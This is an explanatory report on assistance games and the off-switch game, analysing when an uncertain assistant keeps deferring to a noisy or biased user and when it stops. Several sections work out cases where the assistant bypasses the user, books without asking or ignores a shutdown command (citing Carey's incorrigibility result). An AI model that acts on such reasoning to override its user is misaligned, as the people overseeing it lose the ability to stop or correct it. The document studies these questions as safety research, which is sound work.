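# Do the safety benefits of assistance games survive users who are only approximately rational?

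## Assistance games, their claimed safety benefits, and what "approximately rational" means

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing exactly what that person wants. It has two players, a user and an assistant (most papers write "human" and "robot", or H and R). Both players receive the same score, which measures how good the outcome is for the user, but only the user knows the scoring rule. The assistant starts with a guess about the rule and revises it after watching what the user does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) set out the model under the name in its title, usually shortened to CIRL. "Assistance game" is the later and broader name.

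AI systems are usually built to pursue a fixed objective as well as they can. This goes wrong when the objective is slightly off. A vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt gets the most reward by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the CIRL paper, argues that nobody can write down human objectives completely enough to make this approach safe, and that machines should be designed to be uncertain about the objective. He and his colleagues claim that a machine built this way will ask questions, defer to its user and let the user switch it off.

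Those claims depend on the user acting more or less as her preferences would recommend. People often don't, and researchers have argued for a decade about how much of the safety benefit remains in those cases.

### The game, step by step

A CIRL game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and both players' actions, and a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. Its reward function, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), gives a number for each combination of state s, user's action aᴴ and assistant's action aᴿ. The parameter θ (theta) stands for whatever is particular to this user's preferences. It is drawn at the start from a probability distribution that both players know, the prior, but only the user sees its value. Both players then act and see each other's actions, and the same reward counts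 for both.

The assistant learns about θ by Bayes' rule. When it sees the user take action a, it updates its beliefs like this:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ)

Here P(θ) is the assistant's prior belief about the user's preferences θ, and P(a | θ) is the user model, which gives the probability that a person with preferences θ would do a. Most of the dispute about human error concerns the user model.

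A toy case from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrates the update. A user can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. After watching, the assistant makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. The user puts weight θ, between 0 and 1, on paperclips and the rest on staples, and the assistant begins by treating every value of θ as equally likely. Suppose the user makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. Once the assistant sees two staples, it knows that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, so it acts on the average, 1/6. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75 units and the mixed batch is worth 50, so it makes the staples. This reasoning depends on the assistant having the right rule for when the user makes two staples.

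In the same case, a user with θ = 0.49 likes staples very slightly better. Making two staples would bring her 1.02 units now, against 1 for one of each. But if she makes one of each, the assistant goes on to make the mixed batch, worth 50 to her, where 90 staples would have been worth about 46. She therefore does better to take the small immediate loss and send the clearer signal. Some behaviour in these games looks irrational to an observer who assumes that users always take the best immediate option, when the user is in fact teaching the assistant.

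The assumption that the user knows a fixed θ from the start is strong. Hadfield-Menell discussed it in a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research. If θ stands for what would really be good for the user over a lifetime, it may well be fixed, but its link to what she does on a given day is very complicated. If θ stands for what she wants that day, her behaviour tracks it better, but θ changes over time. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) lets θ change in every round, but still requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can alter what the user will want.

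### Three principles and three benefits

Russell condensed the approach into three principles in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and repeats them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

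From these, he and his colleagues draw three benefits. The first is that the assistant gathers information. Russell's 2017 slides, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, list an incentive to ask questions first. This is ordinary value of information, since asking is worthwhile if the answer might change what the assistant does next and the question is little trouble. The second is deference. The assistant does what the user says even when its own estimate points the other way, because her order is evidence about θ, which she can see and it cannot. The third is that the assistant accepts the off switch. Switching it off is also an order, and if the user gives that order only when the assistant is about to do something bad for her, the assistant serves her better by complying. Slides from a 2020 talk by Russell, which TU Wien hosts, present deferring, asking permission and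 allowing the off switch as properties of optimal solutions to the game.

All three depend on the user's actions carrying information about what she wants. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that the off-switch result requires the user's pressing the switch to correlate with the planned action being bad. If her answers, orders and button presses had nothing to do with θ, the assistant would have no reason to ask for them or obey them.

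Advocates of assistance games state the rationality condition loosely. In Russell's 2017 slides, the user "usually acts according to" her values. In a later set, posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), she acts roughly according to θ. In *The Off-Switch Game*, a formal paper on shutdown, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) claim that the robot has an incentive to leave its off switch alone provided the user is "not too irrational".

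### The Boltzmann model

For the authors of *The Off-Switch Game*, a user is approximately rational if her behaviour at least probabilistically follows some utility function, that is, some consistent scoring of outcomes. That covers a great deal. To calculate anything they need a specific pattern of error, and they use the one that most of the field uses, the Boltzmann or noisily rational user. She picks each option a with probability

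P(a) = exp(U(a)/β) / Σ exp(U(b)/β)

where U(a) is how much a is worth to her and the sum runs over all the options b open to her. The number β measures noise. At β = 0 she always picks the best option, and as β grows without limit her choices become coin flips. If the assistant proposes a plan worth U, and her alternative is to stop it and get 0, the formula shrinks to

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

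Suppose one plan is worth 4 units to her and another is worth −2. At β = 1 she approves the good plan 98% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time. At β = 4 she approves the good plan 73% of the time and the bad one 38% of the time. At both values of β she is right more often than wrong, and she makes fewer errors about the plan with more at stake. Her chance of approving a plan depends only on U/β, so a user with β = 4 judges a plan worth 8 units exactly as accurately as a user with β = 1 judges one worth 2.

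Symbols vary between papers, and in the original CIRL paper the parameter λ runs the other way, from 0 for random behaviour to infinity for perfect behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied it in a simulated navigation task in which the user demonstrates a route to teach the assistant. The assistant did best when it expected a moderate amount of noise. If it expects perfect behaviour, it can't tell apart the many different values of θ that have the same best route, and if it expects random behaviour, it learns nothing from the route.

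The model makes assumptions that help the assistant and are easy to miss. The user's errors favor neither approval nor rejection, so she is as likely to reject a plan worth 2 as to approve one worth −2. Her errors also become less likely as the loss from them grows. In *The Off-Switch Game*, the assistant knows β. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the designer of a real system would not know β and would have to guess it.

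### Four ways to fall short

"Imperfectly rational" covers at least four conditions, which affect an assistant in very different ways. An example is an assistant that suggests restaurants to a user who accepts or refuses each one.

She may simply be noisy, sometimes tapping the wrong button or misreading the message. Her errors go in both directions and cancel out over enough evenings, so the assistant still learns what she wants, but it needs more data than it would with a perfectly rational user.

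She may instead have a systematic bias that the assistant knows about. Suppose she refuses every restaurant she has never visited, including those she would love. An assistant with a correct model of this habit draws no false conclusions from her refusals, but it also learns nothing from them. It keeps one benefit, sound beliefs about her preferences, but loses another, its reason to defer to her, because it knows that her refusal of a new place is no evidence about whether she would like it. Better knowledge of her bias therefore makes the assistant more willing to overrule her.

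The same habit causes a different problem when the assistant doesn't know about it and models her as a Boltzmann user. At β = 1, such a user turns down a restaurant worth 2 units to her about 12% of the time, so ten refusals in a row of places worth that much would have a probability below one in a billion. The assistant therefore concludes with great confidence that she dislikes them, and becomes more confident with each further refusal. Russell (2022) points out in *If We Succeed* that a machine that watches someone lose at chess, and assumes the player is perfectly rational, might well conclude that the player wanted to lose. His remedy is for the machine to take account of how people actually think, which amounts to turning unknown biases into known ones.

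Finally, her preferences may be incoherent. Suppose she reliably picks Thai over Italian, Italian over Mexican, and Mexican over Thai. No scoring of the three cuisines produces that pattern, even allowing for small errors. Unlike in the other three cases, there is no true θ for the assistant to find, and it is unclear what it means for the user to see θ at the start of the game. Preferences that change over time need not be incoherent, since a person can have one consistent set this year and another the next.

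### Two things that might degrade gracefully

Defenders of assistance games can reasonably argue that a little irrationality should do only a little harm. This claim could be about the value the user gets or about the assistant's decision to defer, and irrationality affects the two differently.

Suppose the assistant thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth +4 or −2 to the user. Going ahead without asking is worth 1 unit on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. The table gives the average value of asking a Boltzmann user first.

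| Noise (β) | She approves if the plan is worth +4 | She approves if it is worth −2 | Average value of asking | Assistant's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 2.00 | ask |
| 1 | 98% | 12% | 1.84 | ask |
| 4 | 73% | 38% | 1.08 | ask |
| 5 | 69% | 40% | 0.98 | go ahead (1.00) |

The value falls gradually from 2 to 1 and then stays there. The incentive to defer, written Δ in the literature, is the value of asking minus the value of the best alternative, and it also falls gradually, from 1 to just below 0. But somewhere between β = 4 and β = 5 the assistant abruptly stops asking, and the chance that a bad plan goes through jumps from about 20% to 50%. The user's average outcome barely changes, because more good plans go through as well, but anyone relying on her ability to say no would notice immediately.

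The smooth fall in value also depends on the assistant being right about the stakes. If the bad outcome would really leave her 50 units worse off and the assistant thinks the loss would be 2, then a user at β = 4 would almost never approve it, and asking her would be worth about 1.5, while going ahead without her would lose 23 on average. Hadfield-Menell's own case for robustness, in the interview with Filan, assumes that people's mistakes are related to how bad the results are. He argued that there is then, at least in theory, some bound on how badly the assistant can do with what it learns from them.

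The table also shows why "not too irrational" doesn't correspond to a fixed level of β. If both possible values of the plan double, the assistant keeps asking the user at up to twice the noise level. If the assistant is nearly certain that the plan is good, it stops asking even a much more careful user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between the user's errors and the assistant's doubt, and they leave the effects of a wrong model to future work.

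The critics start from that omission. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives the user an error rate under 1%, yet the assistant still ignores the shutdown command because its model of the reward is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, address reward inference in general, which includes the assistant's learning. They argue that behaviour alone can't show which of a person's choices are mistakes, so the assistant has to assume something about her errors and can't test that assumption by watching her.

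## Accepting the off switch when the user makes random mistakes

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to keep itself running. A robot sent for coffee can't fetch it if it is switched off, so disabling the switch helps it do its job, even if nobody gave it an urge to survive. Soares and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried to adjust a given objective so that a machine would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. At best, they got a machine that was indifferent between disabling its switch and pressing the switch itself. In the Off-Switch Game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead left the machine uncertain about what its user wants and worked out when that uncertainty alone gives it a reason to leave her in control of the switch.

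### The game and the incentive to defer

The assistant has a plan that would be worth U to the user. U can be negative. The assistant doesn't know U but has a probability distribution over its possible values. The assistant moves first and has three options. It can carry out the plan without giving the user a chance to stop it, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait. The user then either lets the plan go ahead, which yields U, or switches the assistant off, which yields 0. Waiting doesn't change these payoffs, and the game ends after this one plan.

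Write π(U) for the probability that she lets a plan of value U go ahead. Averaged over the assistant's beliefs, waiting is worth E[π(U)U]. Without her, the assistant would act if the plan's average value E[U] was positive and would switch itself off otherwise, so its best alternative is worth the larger of E[U] and 0. The incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

If E[U] is positive, the assistant's alternative to waiting is to act, and Δ = −E[(1 − π(U))U]. Since 1 − π(U) is the probability that she refuses, Δ is the harm the assistant expects her refusals to prevent, minus the benefit it expects them to block. This is positive only if her refusal would lead the assistant to expect the plan to be bad for her. If E[U] is negative, the alternative is to drop the plan, and Δ = E[π(U)U], which is positive only if her approval would lead the assistant to expect the plan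 to be good for her. So the assistant has a positive incentive to wait for her verdict only when that verdict could change its decision.

If she pressed the switch at random, like a bolt of lightning that happens to cut the power, Δ could therefore never be positive.

### A perfectly rational user

A perfectly rational user approves the plan if U is at least 0 and refuses it otherwise. Let G be the expected gain from good plans, which is the average of U with negative values replaced by 0. Let L be the expected loss from bad plans, which is the average of −U with negative values replaced by 0. Then E[U] = G − L.

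Because she stops everything bad and nothing good, waiting is worth G. The alternative is worth G − L or 0, whichever is larger. Subtracting gives

Δ = min(G, L)

Neither G nor L can be negative, so Δ can't be either. If the assistant gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad, G and L are both positive, and so is Δ. This proves the first theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that an assistant facing a rational user never does better by bypassing her or by switching itself off. The result holds however confident the assistant is, because a refusal from this user would prove the plan bad even if the assistant had been 99.9% sure it was good.

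The proof also shows how the incentive can disappear. Suppose the assistant is certain of U. If U is positive, Δ = −(1 − π(U))U, which is zero if she is sure to approve and negative if there is any chance that she won't. If U is negative, Δ = π(U)U, which is zero if she is sure to refuse and negative otherwise. This is Corollary 1, which holds that an assistant certain of the reward defers only to a perfectly rational user. Even then it gains nothing by deferring, because the two options tie. (The formula printed in the paper attaches these two expressions to the wrong signs of U, but the corollary is correct.)

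The certainty here has to cover the plan's value as well as the user's tastes. An assistant might know exactly what she likes in a hotel but not know, as she does, that the hotel in its plan is being renovated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a user's refusal is still informative when she knows a crucial fact that the machine lacks.

### Theorem 2: doubt against error

For a user who makes mistakes, they assume that the assistant's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Here μ is the assistant's best estimate of the plan's value, and σ is its doubt about that estimate. Their second theorem is

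Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

The slope of the approval curve, π′(U), is how quickly her probability of approving rises as the plan improves. C is a correction, in which she overrides what the assistant would have done on its own. If μ is positive, the assistant would have acted, so a correction is a refusal. If μ is negative, it would have switched itself off, so a correction is an approval.

The derivation needs one fact about the normal distribution. Its density p satisfies (u − μ)p(u) = −σ²p′(u). Multiply both sides by π(u), integrate over all u, and use integration by parts on the right-hand side. The result is E[(U − μ)π(U)] = σ²E[π′(U)], which rearranges to

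E[π(U)U] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]

Δ is this value of waiting minus the value of the best alternative. If μ is at least 0, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ, so Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − μ(1 − E[π(U)]), where 1 − E[π(U)] is the overall probability that she refuses. If μ is negative, the best alternative is worth 0, so Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|E[π(U)], where E[π(U)] is the overall probability that she approves. In both cases, |μ| multiplies the probability of a correction, as the theorem states. The published proof sketch assigns the two cases to the wrong signs of μ, so following it literally doesn't give the theorem.

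The second term, |μ| Pr(C), is the expected loss from her corrections if they were unrelated to the plan's value. Each correction would then give up, on average, the |μ| units by which the assistant's favourite option beats the other. The first term measures how much her corrections make up for this by tracking the plan's real value. It is large when the assistant is very uncertain about that value and her approvals respond strongly to differences in value within the range the assistant thinks plausible. If better plans were on average more likely to be refused, E[π′(U)] would be negative and the assistant would never wait.

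The derivation does not require the user's errors to be symmetric, so the formula also covers biased users. For example, a user who refuses nearly everything makes frequent but uninformative corrections.

For the Boltzmann user, the slope is π(1 − π)/β. The product π(1 − π) is largest when her choice is close to a coin flip and almost zero when the assistant could predict her answer. The assistant therefore has little reason to wait if she is almost certain to refuse or if β is large.

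If μ is exactly 0, the second term vanishes. The assistant then waits for any user who is more likely to approve an action the more valuable it is, however noisy her choices are. How much error the assistant tolerates depends on how strongly it already favors acting or switching off.

A user with normally distributed errors shows how strongly. Suppose she approves whenever U plus a random error with standard deviation τ comes out above 0. With s = √(σ² + τ²), and with φ and Φ for the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, the theorem becomes

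Δ = (σ²/s) φ(μ/s) − |μ| Φ(−|μ|/s)

With μ = σ = 1, Δ is about 0.083 for a user with no noise, 0.054 at τ = 0.5, and −0.020 at τ = 1. It changes sign at about τ = 0.88. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates, keeping σ at 1. These figures come from the formula, not from measurements of real users.

| Assistant's estimate μ | Chance it gives the plan of being good | Δ with a perfect user | Noise τ at which it stops waiting |
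|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.399 | never |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.198 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.083 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.008 | 0.47 |

An assistant that is 98% sure still waits for a user whose errors are about half as large as its own doubt. It therefore tolerates a fair amount of error, but at that level of certainty it expects to gain almost nothing by waiting.

### The toddler and the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car has little doubt about what it should do, so σ is small, and the toddler cannot judge whether something is wrong with the driving, so β is large. Both push Δ below zero, so the car should drive on. They add that the argument concerns the passenger's capacity to reason, so it does not justify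 ignoring an adult with a physical disability.

The car's confidence is justified in this example, but Δ depends on the car's σ whether or not that σ is reasonable. A car whose σ is far too small would also ignore a competent adult, since by Corollary 1 an assistant that is certain of the plan's value doesn't defer to anyone who might err.

A designer could respond by making the assistant less sure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this in a modified game where the designer knows how a population of customers values plans, and each customer gives a noisy signal of her own preference. The designer can program the assistant to treat this signal as less reliable than it is, which keeps σ high and raises Δ. But the assistant delivers the most value when it is as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Deference beyond that point reduces value, and the loss is larger when the assistant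 has more plans to choose from.

An assistant with no idea what its customer wants can't tell which plan to propose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a similar trade-off. A robot that is too sure of what an irrational human wants has less incentive to let her switch it off, while one that is too unsure asks her so many questions that it is of little use.

### Booking a hotel with a fixed error rate

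Russell illustrates the game in *Human Compatible* with an assistant that may book its user an expensive hotel. The assistant thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks a rational user, she approves with probability 60%, and the hotels she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

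Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shifts the range so that it runs from −10 to 90. The assistant is now 90% sure that she will like the hotel. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the assistant still asks, but gains only half a unit. Neth's wider criticism is that assistants might not value learning in the first place, but here he lets her answer be wrong with a small fixed probability ε. He suggests that the error could come from a noisy channel, on which the assistant mistakes a yes for a no, or from users who lie about their preferences or deceive themselves.

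The effect of a fixed error rate is easy to work out in general. The user approves a good plan with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so waiting is worth (1 − ε)G − εL. Subtracting the best alternative gives

Δ = min(G, L) − ε(G + L)

Deferring is therefore best only if ε is at most min(G, L)/(G + L). For the range from −40 to 60, G is 18 and L is 8, so the limit is 8/26, or about 31%. For the range from −10 to 90, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so the limit is 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. Neth also reports the 1.2% figure, but the general formula and the 31% are this report's own calculations.

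A user who errs 2% of the time is very reliable by most standards, but an assistant would still expect 39.7 from asking and 40 from booking, so it would book without asking.

Neth remarks that he can build a similar example for any error rate above zero by making the assistant more confident. If the values run from −1 to 99, the assistant is 99% sure that the hotel is good, and the formula gives a tolerated error rate of only about 0.01%, or one wrong answer in 10,000. Lowering the chance of a bad hotel from 10% to 1% has cut the tolerated error rate by a factor of about 120. Her refusal now prevents much less harm on average, because bad hotels are rarer and the worst possible one is less bad.

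### Errors that get rarer as the stakes rise

A fixed error rate suits human judgement less well than it suits a noisy telephone line, because people are more likely to notice a terrible plan than a slightly disappointing one. The Boltzmann model includes this tendency, which makes a big difference when the assistant is confident. The table compares the two kinds of error in both versions of the hotel example. The Boltzmann columns are also illustrative calculations.

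| Value of the hotel | Highest fixed error rate at which the assistant asks | Highest β at which it asks | Share of hotels that a user with this β misjudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 31% | 43 | 36% |
| −10 to 90 | 1.2% | 6.6 | 8% |

The less confident assistant accepts about as many mistakes from either kind of user before it stops deferring to her. The confident assistant accepts more than six times as many from a Boltzmann user, because her mistakes fall mostly on hotels worth close to zero. At β = 6.6 she refuses a hotel worth 5 about a third of the time, but one worth 45 only about once in 900 times. She approves roughly a third of the bad hotels, though most of those are only mildly bad.

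The difference is clearest for a plan with two possible values, +g and −g. A refusal from a Boltzmann user multiplies the odds that the plan is bad by e^(g/β). The assistant therefore waits for her if its own odds that the plan is good are below e^(g/β) to 1. If g equals β, the limit is 2.7 to 1, and an assistant that is more than 73% sure goes ahead without her. If g is ten times β, the limit is about 22,000 to 1. For a user with a fixed error rate of 1%, the limit is 99 to 1 whatever the value of g.

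So if users err as the Boltzmann model predicts, the assistant asks most reliably when asking matters most, and it must be extremely confident in its plan before it bypasses the user. This is the model's best argument that random mistakes are manageable. It rests on the claim that errors become exponentially rarer as their consequences get worse. But a user who misunderstands a complicated plan can approve a disaster as easily as a minor disappointment, and the fixed error rate may describe her better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the Boltzmann pattern a very simple kind of suboptimality and say that how people actually decide is complex and hard to model.

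### An assistant that learns from noisy choices

In the original game, the assistant's belief about U is given. An assistant in use would have to form that belief from the user's past behaviour, which contains the same kind of mistakes as her use of the switch. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, rebuilt the game to include this step. They also objected to an earlier reformulation in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* because its irrational human minimises her own utility, which is an odd picture of human error, and its robot never learns her preferences.

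In their version, the user first sends a message listing her choices between pairs of options. Their running example is risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. She judges each recipe by its value to her plus a separate random error, so she chooses almost at random between recipes she likes about equally and almost never errs when one is much better.

The assistant fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to these choices. This gives it a range of plausible value functions instead of a single best guess. It uses them to estimate the value of a new recipe and of the best one she already knows, with a measure of uncertainty for each. It then serves the new recipe, serves the old one, or lets her decide. If she decides, her choice is subject to new random errors.

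Benavoli and colleagues prove that, in this game, letting a rational user decide is always optimal if the assistant is uncertain, and never worse than the alternatives if it has no uncertainty. They also prove that if the user makes random errors, letting her decide is never optimal when the assistant has no uncertainty. When the assistant is uncertain, whether letting such a user decide is optimal depends on the numbers.

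The numbers follow the formula already given for normally distributed errors. The known recipe counts as 0, μ and σ describe the assistant's estimate of the difference between the two recipes, and τ² is twice the variance of a single error because each recipe has its own error. Their expression for the value of deferring then reduces to the same Δ. The result of the original game therefore still holds when the assistant has to learn her preferences from error-prone choices. The assistant's uncertainty is necessary for it to defer to an error-prone user, but not sufficient.

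They also ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a random value function, generated 30 noisy choices from it, and had the assistant decide using one of four methods for computing its beliefs. Three of the methods track uncertainty with varying accuracy, and the assistant's decisions differed little between them. The fourth keeps only the most probable value function, which they treat as equivalent to estimating utility with an ordinary neural network, and the assistant using it never let the user decide.

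This assistant had seen the same 30 choices as the others and had no better information about the user, but it kept no record of its uncertainty, so it behaved like an assistant that is certain. This makes Corollary 1 more worrying than it first appears, because no machine will have a perfect model of a person's preferences, but many discard their uncertainty.

The simulated users were an easy case for the assistant because their errors had exactly the form it assumed, and because the prior distribution over value functions and the noise level are common knowledge in the game. Benavoli and colleagues accept that real applications are unlikely to have such a shared prior.

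Two variations show how much the guarantee for a rational user depends on details of the game. In one, the user's errors aren't random. When the values of two options differ by less than some threshold, she can't tell them apart and picks both. Uncertainty is still necessary in this variation.

In the other variation, communicating with the user carries a penalty. An assistant with no uncertainty never lets her decide, even if she is perfectly rational, because asking her is now worse than not asking, whereas the two tied in Corollary 1. An uncertain assistant lets her decide only if the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. In Neth's hotel example, that benefit is half a unit, so any larger penalty would stop the assistant from asking a user who never makes a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues advise users who value the off switch not to penalise messages to the assistant.

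All of these games treat shutdown as the rejection of one plan. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit instruction to shut down, which the user sends along with her choices, and keeps her random errors. The robot can block its own shutdown or cause it, and the design is partly meant to prevent both.

### What degrades gracefully

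In these games, as in the earlier example of a plan worth +4 or −2, the user's average outcome worsens smoothly as she makes more random mistakes, but her control drops suddenly when the assistant stops asking.

The drop in safety can be steep. With the hotel worth between −10 and 90, a user who errs 1.2% of the time approves about one bad hotel in 80. Since only a tenth of hotels are bad, a bad booking goes through in about 0.12% of cases. If her error rate rises slightly above the limit, the assistant books without asking, and bad bookings jump to 10% of cases.

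The first theorem's guarantee that the assistant will defer, whatever it believes, also depends on the user being perfectly rational. With any fixed error rate above zero, some beliefs lead the assistant to bypass her. Boltzmann noise has the same effect if the assistant is confident enough.

Neth regards this as a serious loss. Part of the appeal of the Off-Switch Game was that designers wouldn't need to write down the user's preferences correctly, because the assistant would defer to her anyway. Once she can make mistakes, the assistant's willingness to defer depends on its prior, and Neth sees no reason to think a correct prior is easier to write down than a correct reward.

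He applies this to a case from Russell in which a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. Suppose the machine is 99% sure that people would accept the plan, and that the gain if it is right is as large as the loss if it is wrong. If the machine thinks their answer has a 2% chance of being wrong whatever the stakes, it goes ahead without asking. If it expects them to err like Boltzmann users, it asks when the stakes exceed about 4.6 times β.

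## Accepting the off switch when the user's mistakes have a direction

The users in the calculations so far were as likely to refuse a good plan as to approve an equally bad one. Real people often err more in one direction. Someone who has had trouble with a booking assistant may refuse most of what it proposes, and someone in a hurry may approve all of it. These errors don't cancel out. Their size matters as well as their number, because a user who refuses ten slightly good hotels loses far less than one who refuses ten superb ones.

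### Wrongful stops against rightful ones

The Boltzmann formula cannot represent a user's tendency to err in one direction. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, by Wängberg and colleagues, drops both the formula and the assumption that the assistant's beliefs follow a normal distribution. In their version, the assistant can have separate beliefs about how often the user is right about good plans and how often she is right about bad ones.

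Game theory assumes rational players, so the model replaces the erring user with two rational ones, one who maximises the original user's utility and one who minimises it. Chance decides which of them plays and whether the plan is good or bad, which makes four cases. The user and the assistant want the same thing in two of the cases and are opponents in the other two, and the assistant has to choose without knowing which case it is in.

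Benavoli and colleagues are right that this is psychologically odd, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic when she can only approve or refuse, because the wrong choice is then also the one that minimises her utility. The objection would matter if she had a third option, such as asking for a cheaper hotel, because people who make mistakes don't reliably pick the worst option.

Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probabilities that the plan is good and that it is bad. Let e⁺ be the average value of a good plan and e⁻ the average value of a bad one, which is a negative number. She approves a good plan with probability r⁺ and refuses a bad one with probability r⁻. Acting without her is worth

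p⁺e⁺ + p⁻e⁻

If the assistant waits, a good plan goes ahead only when she judges it correctly and a bad plan only when she misjudges it, so waiting is worth

p⁺r⁺e⁺ + p⁻(1 − r⁻)e⁻

Subtracting the second from the first, acting beats waiting if and only if

p⁺(1 − r⁺)e⁺ > p⁻r⁻|e⁻|

The left side is the expected loss from wrongful stops, and the right side is the expected gain from rightful ones. The printed theorem has r⁻ where 1 − r⁻ belongs. As printed, bad plans would go ahead when she is right about them, and a perfect user would be worth the same as no user. The corollary then gives an expression that can never be positive, which would mean the assistant never has reason to bypass anyone. The last steps of the corollary's proof are correct and agree with the condition above.

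Wängberg and colleagues claim that five numbers (p⁺, r⁺, r⁻, e⁺ and e⁻) determine the assistant's choice for any pattern of error. That is true only if the user's chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how good a good plan is or how bad a bad plan is. In the confident version of the hotel example, where values run evenly from −10 to 90, a user who wrongly refuses the hotels worth between 0 and 10 refuses one good hotel in nine. The average good hotel is worth 45, so the expected loss calculated from the five numbers is 0.9 × 1/9 × 45 = 4.5. But the hotels she refuses are worth only 5 on average, so the real loss is 0.5. The condition becomes exact if e⁺ and e⁻ stand for the average values of the good and bad plans that she refuses.

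### The over-cautious user

Suppose she approves a hotel only if it is worth more than b to her. In the confident version she refuses everything from −10 up to b, and those hotels are worth (b − 10)/2 on average. Below b = 10 that average is negative, so her refusals do more good than harm and the assistant asks. At b = 10 good and harm cancel and the incentive to defer is gone. In the less confident version, where the values run from −40 to 60, she can be much more cautious, and the incentive vanishes at b = 40. For both ranges

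Δ = (m² − b²)/200

where −m is the value of the worst possible hotel. The assistant will put up with her caution as long as her threshold is no further above zero than the worst hotel is below it.

The assistant tolerates more of these mistakes than random ones because they fall on the hotels that matter least to the user. At b = 10 she misjudges a tenth of all hotels, whereas the same assistant stops accepting the off switch from a user with a fixed error rate of little more than 1.2%. In the less confident version, she misjudges 40% at b = 40, compared with a limit of 31% for a fixed error rate.

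However, the change at the limit is more abrupt than it was with noise. Up to the limit, she stops every bad hotel. Just past it, the assistant books the bad hotels along with the good, and the bad ones make up a tenth of all bookings in the first version and 40% in the second. She loses her veto because of the good hotels she turned down, even though she never approved a bad one.

The assistant calculates that booking without asking is better for her. With b = 20 in the confident version, asking her is worth 38.5 on average and booking is worth 40. This calculation gives no weight to whether she made the decision, because the game's reward is the same for a hotel she approved as for one the assistant booked without telling her.

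### The lenient user

A lenient user approves any hotel worth more than −c, so she never refuses a good one. The expected loss from wrongful stops is therefore zero, and acting can't beat waiting as long as the plan looks good on average. The same is true for any user who approves all the good plans, whatever she does with the bad ones. The assistant will keep asking the lenient user even though she approves some harmful plans.

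The table shows this calculation for hotels worth between −40 and 60, of which 40 in every 100 are bad. The thresholds are invented for illustration.

| The user approves hotels worth more than | Incentive to defer (Δ) | What the assistant does | Bad hotels booked, per 100 proposals | Good hotels lost, per 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect) | 8.0 | asks | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 3.5 | asks | 0 | 30 |
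| 45 | −2.1 | books without asking | 40 | 0 |
| −20 | 6.0 | asks | 20 | 0 |
| −35 | 1.9 | asks | 35 | 0 |

The assistant keeps consulting the user in the last row, who catches 5 bad hotels out of 40, but bypasses the user in the third row, who would have caught all of them. An assistant that asks permission is therefore not necessarily safe, and the strength of its incentive to ask is a poor guide to how much harm asking prevents.

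If the plan looks bad on average, the lenient user can remove the assistant's incentive to ask, and the over-cautious user can't. For hotels worth between −60 and 40, an assistant that couldn't ask would drop the idea. If a lenient user approves everything above, say, −45, the hotels she approves are still bad on average, so the assistant does better to switch itself off. Of these two biases, then, only over-caution ever leads the assistant to act without permission, and only on plans it already favours. Leniency can at most lead it to drop a plan without asking, which is safe wherever doing nothing is safe.

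### Mistakes about the biggest plans

The user loses little by being cautious about middling hotels. Suppose instead that she judges most hotels correctly but refuses any that look too good to be true. In the confident version, if she turns down everything worth more than 80, she is wrong about a tenth of all hotels, just as the over-cautious user was at b = 10. But those refusals lose her 8.5 on average, while stopping the bad hotels gains her only 0.5. The assistant would accept the off switch only if her refusals started at about 89.4, where they affect around 0.6% of hotels. So the same assistant with the same beliefs can tolerate a mistake rate of at most 10%, 1.2% or 0.6%, depending on which hotels the mistakes affect.

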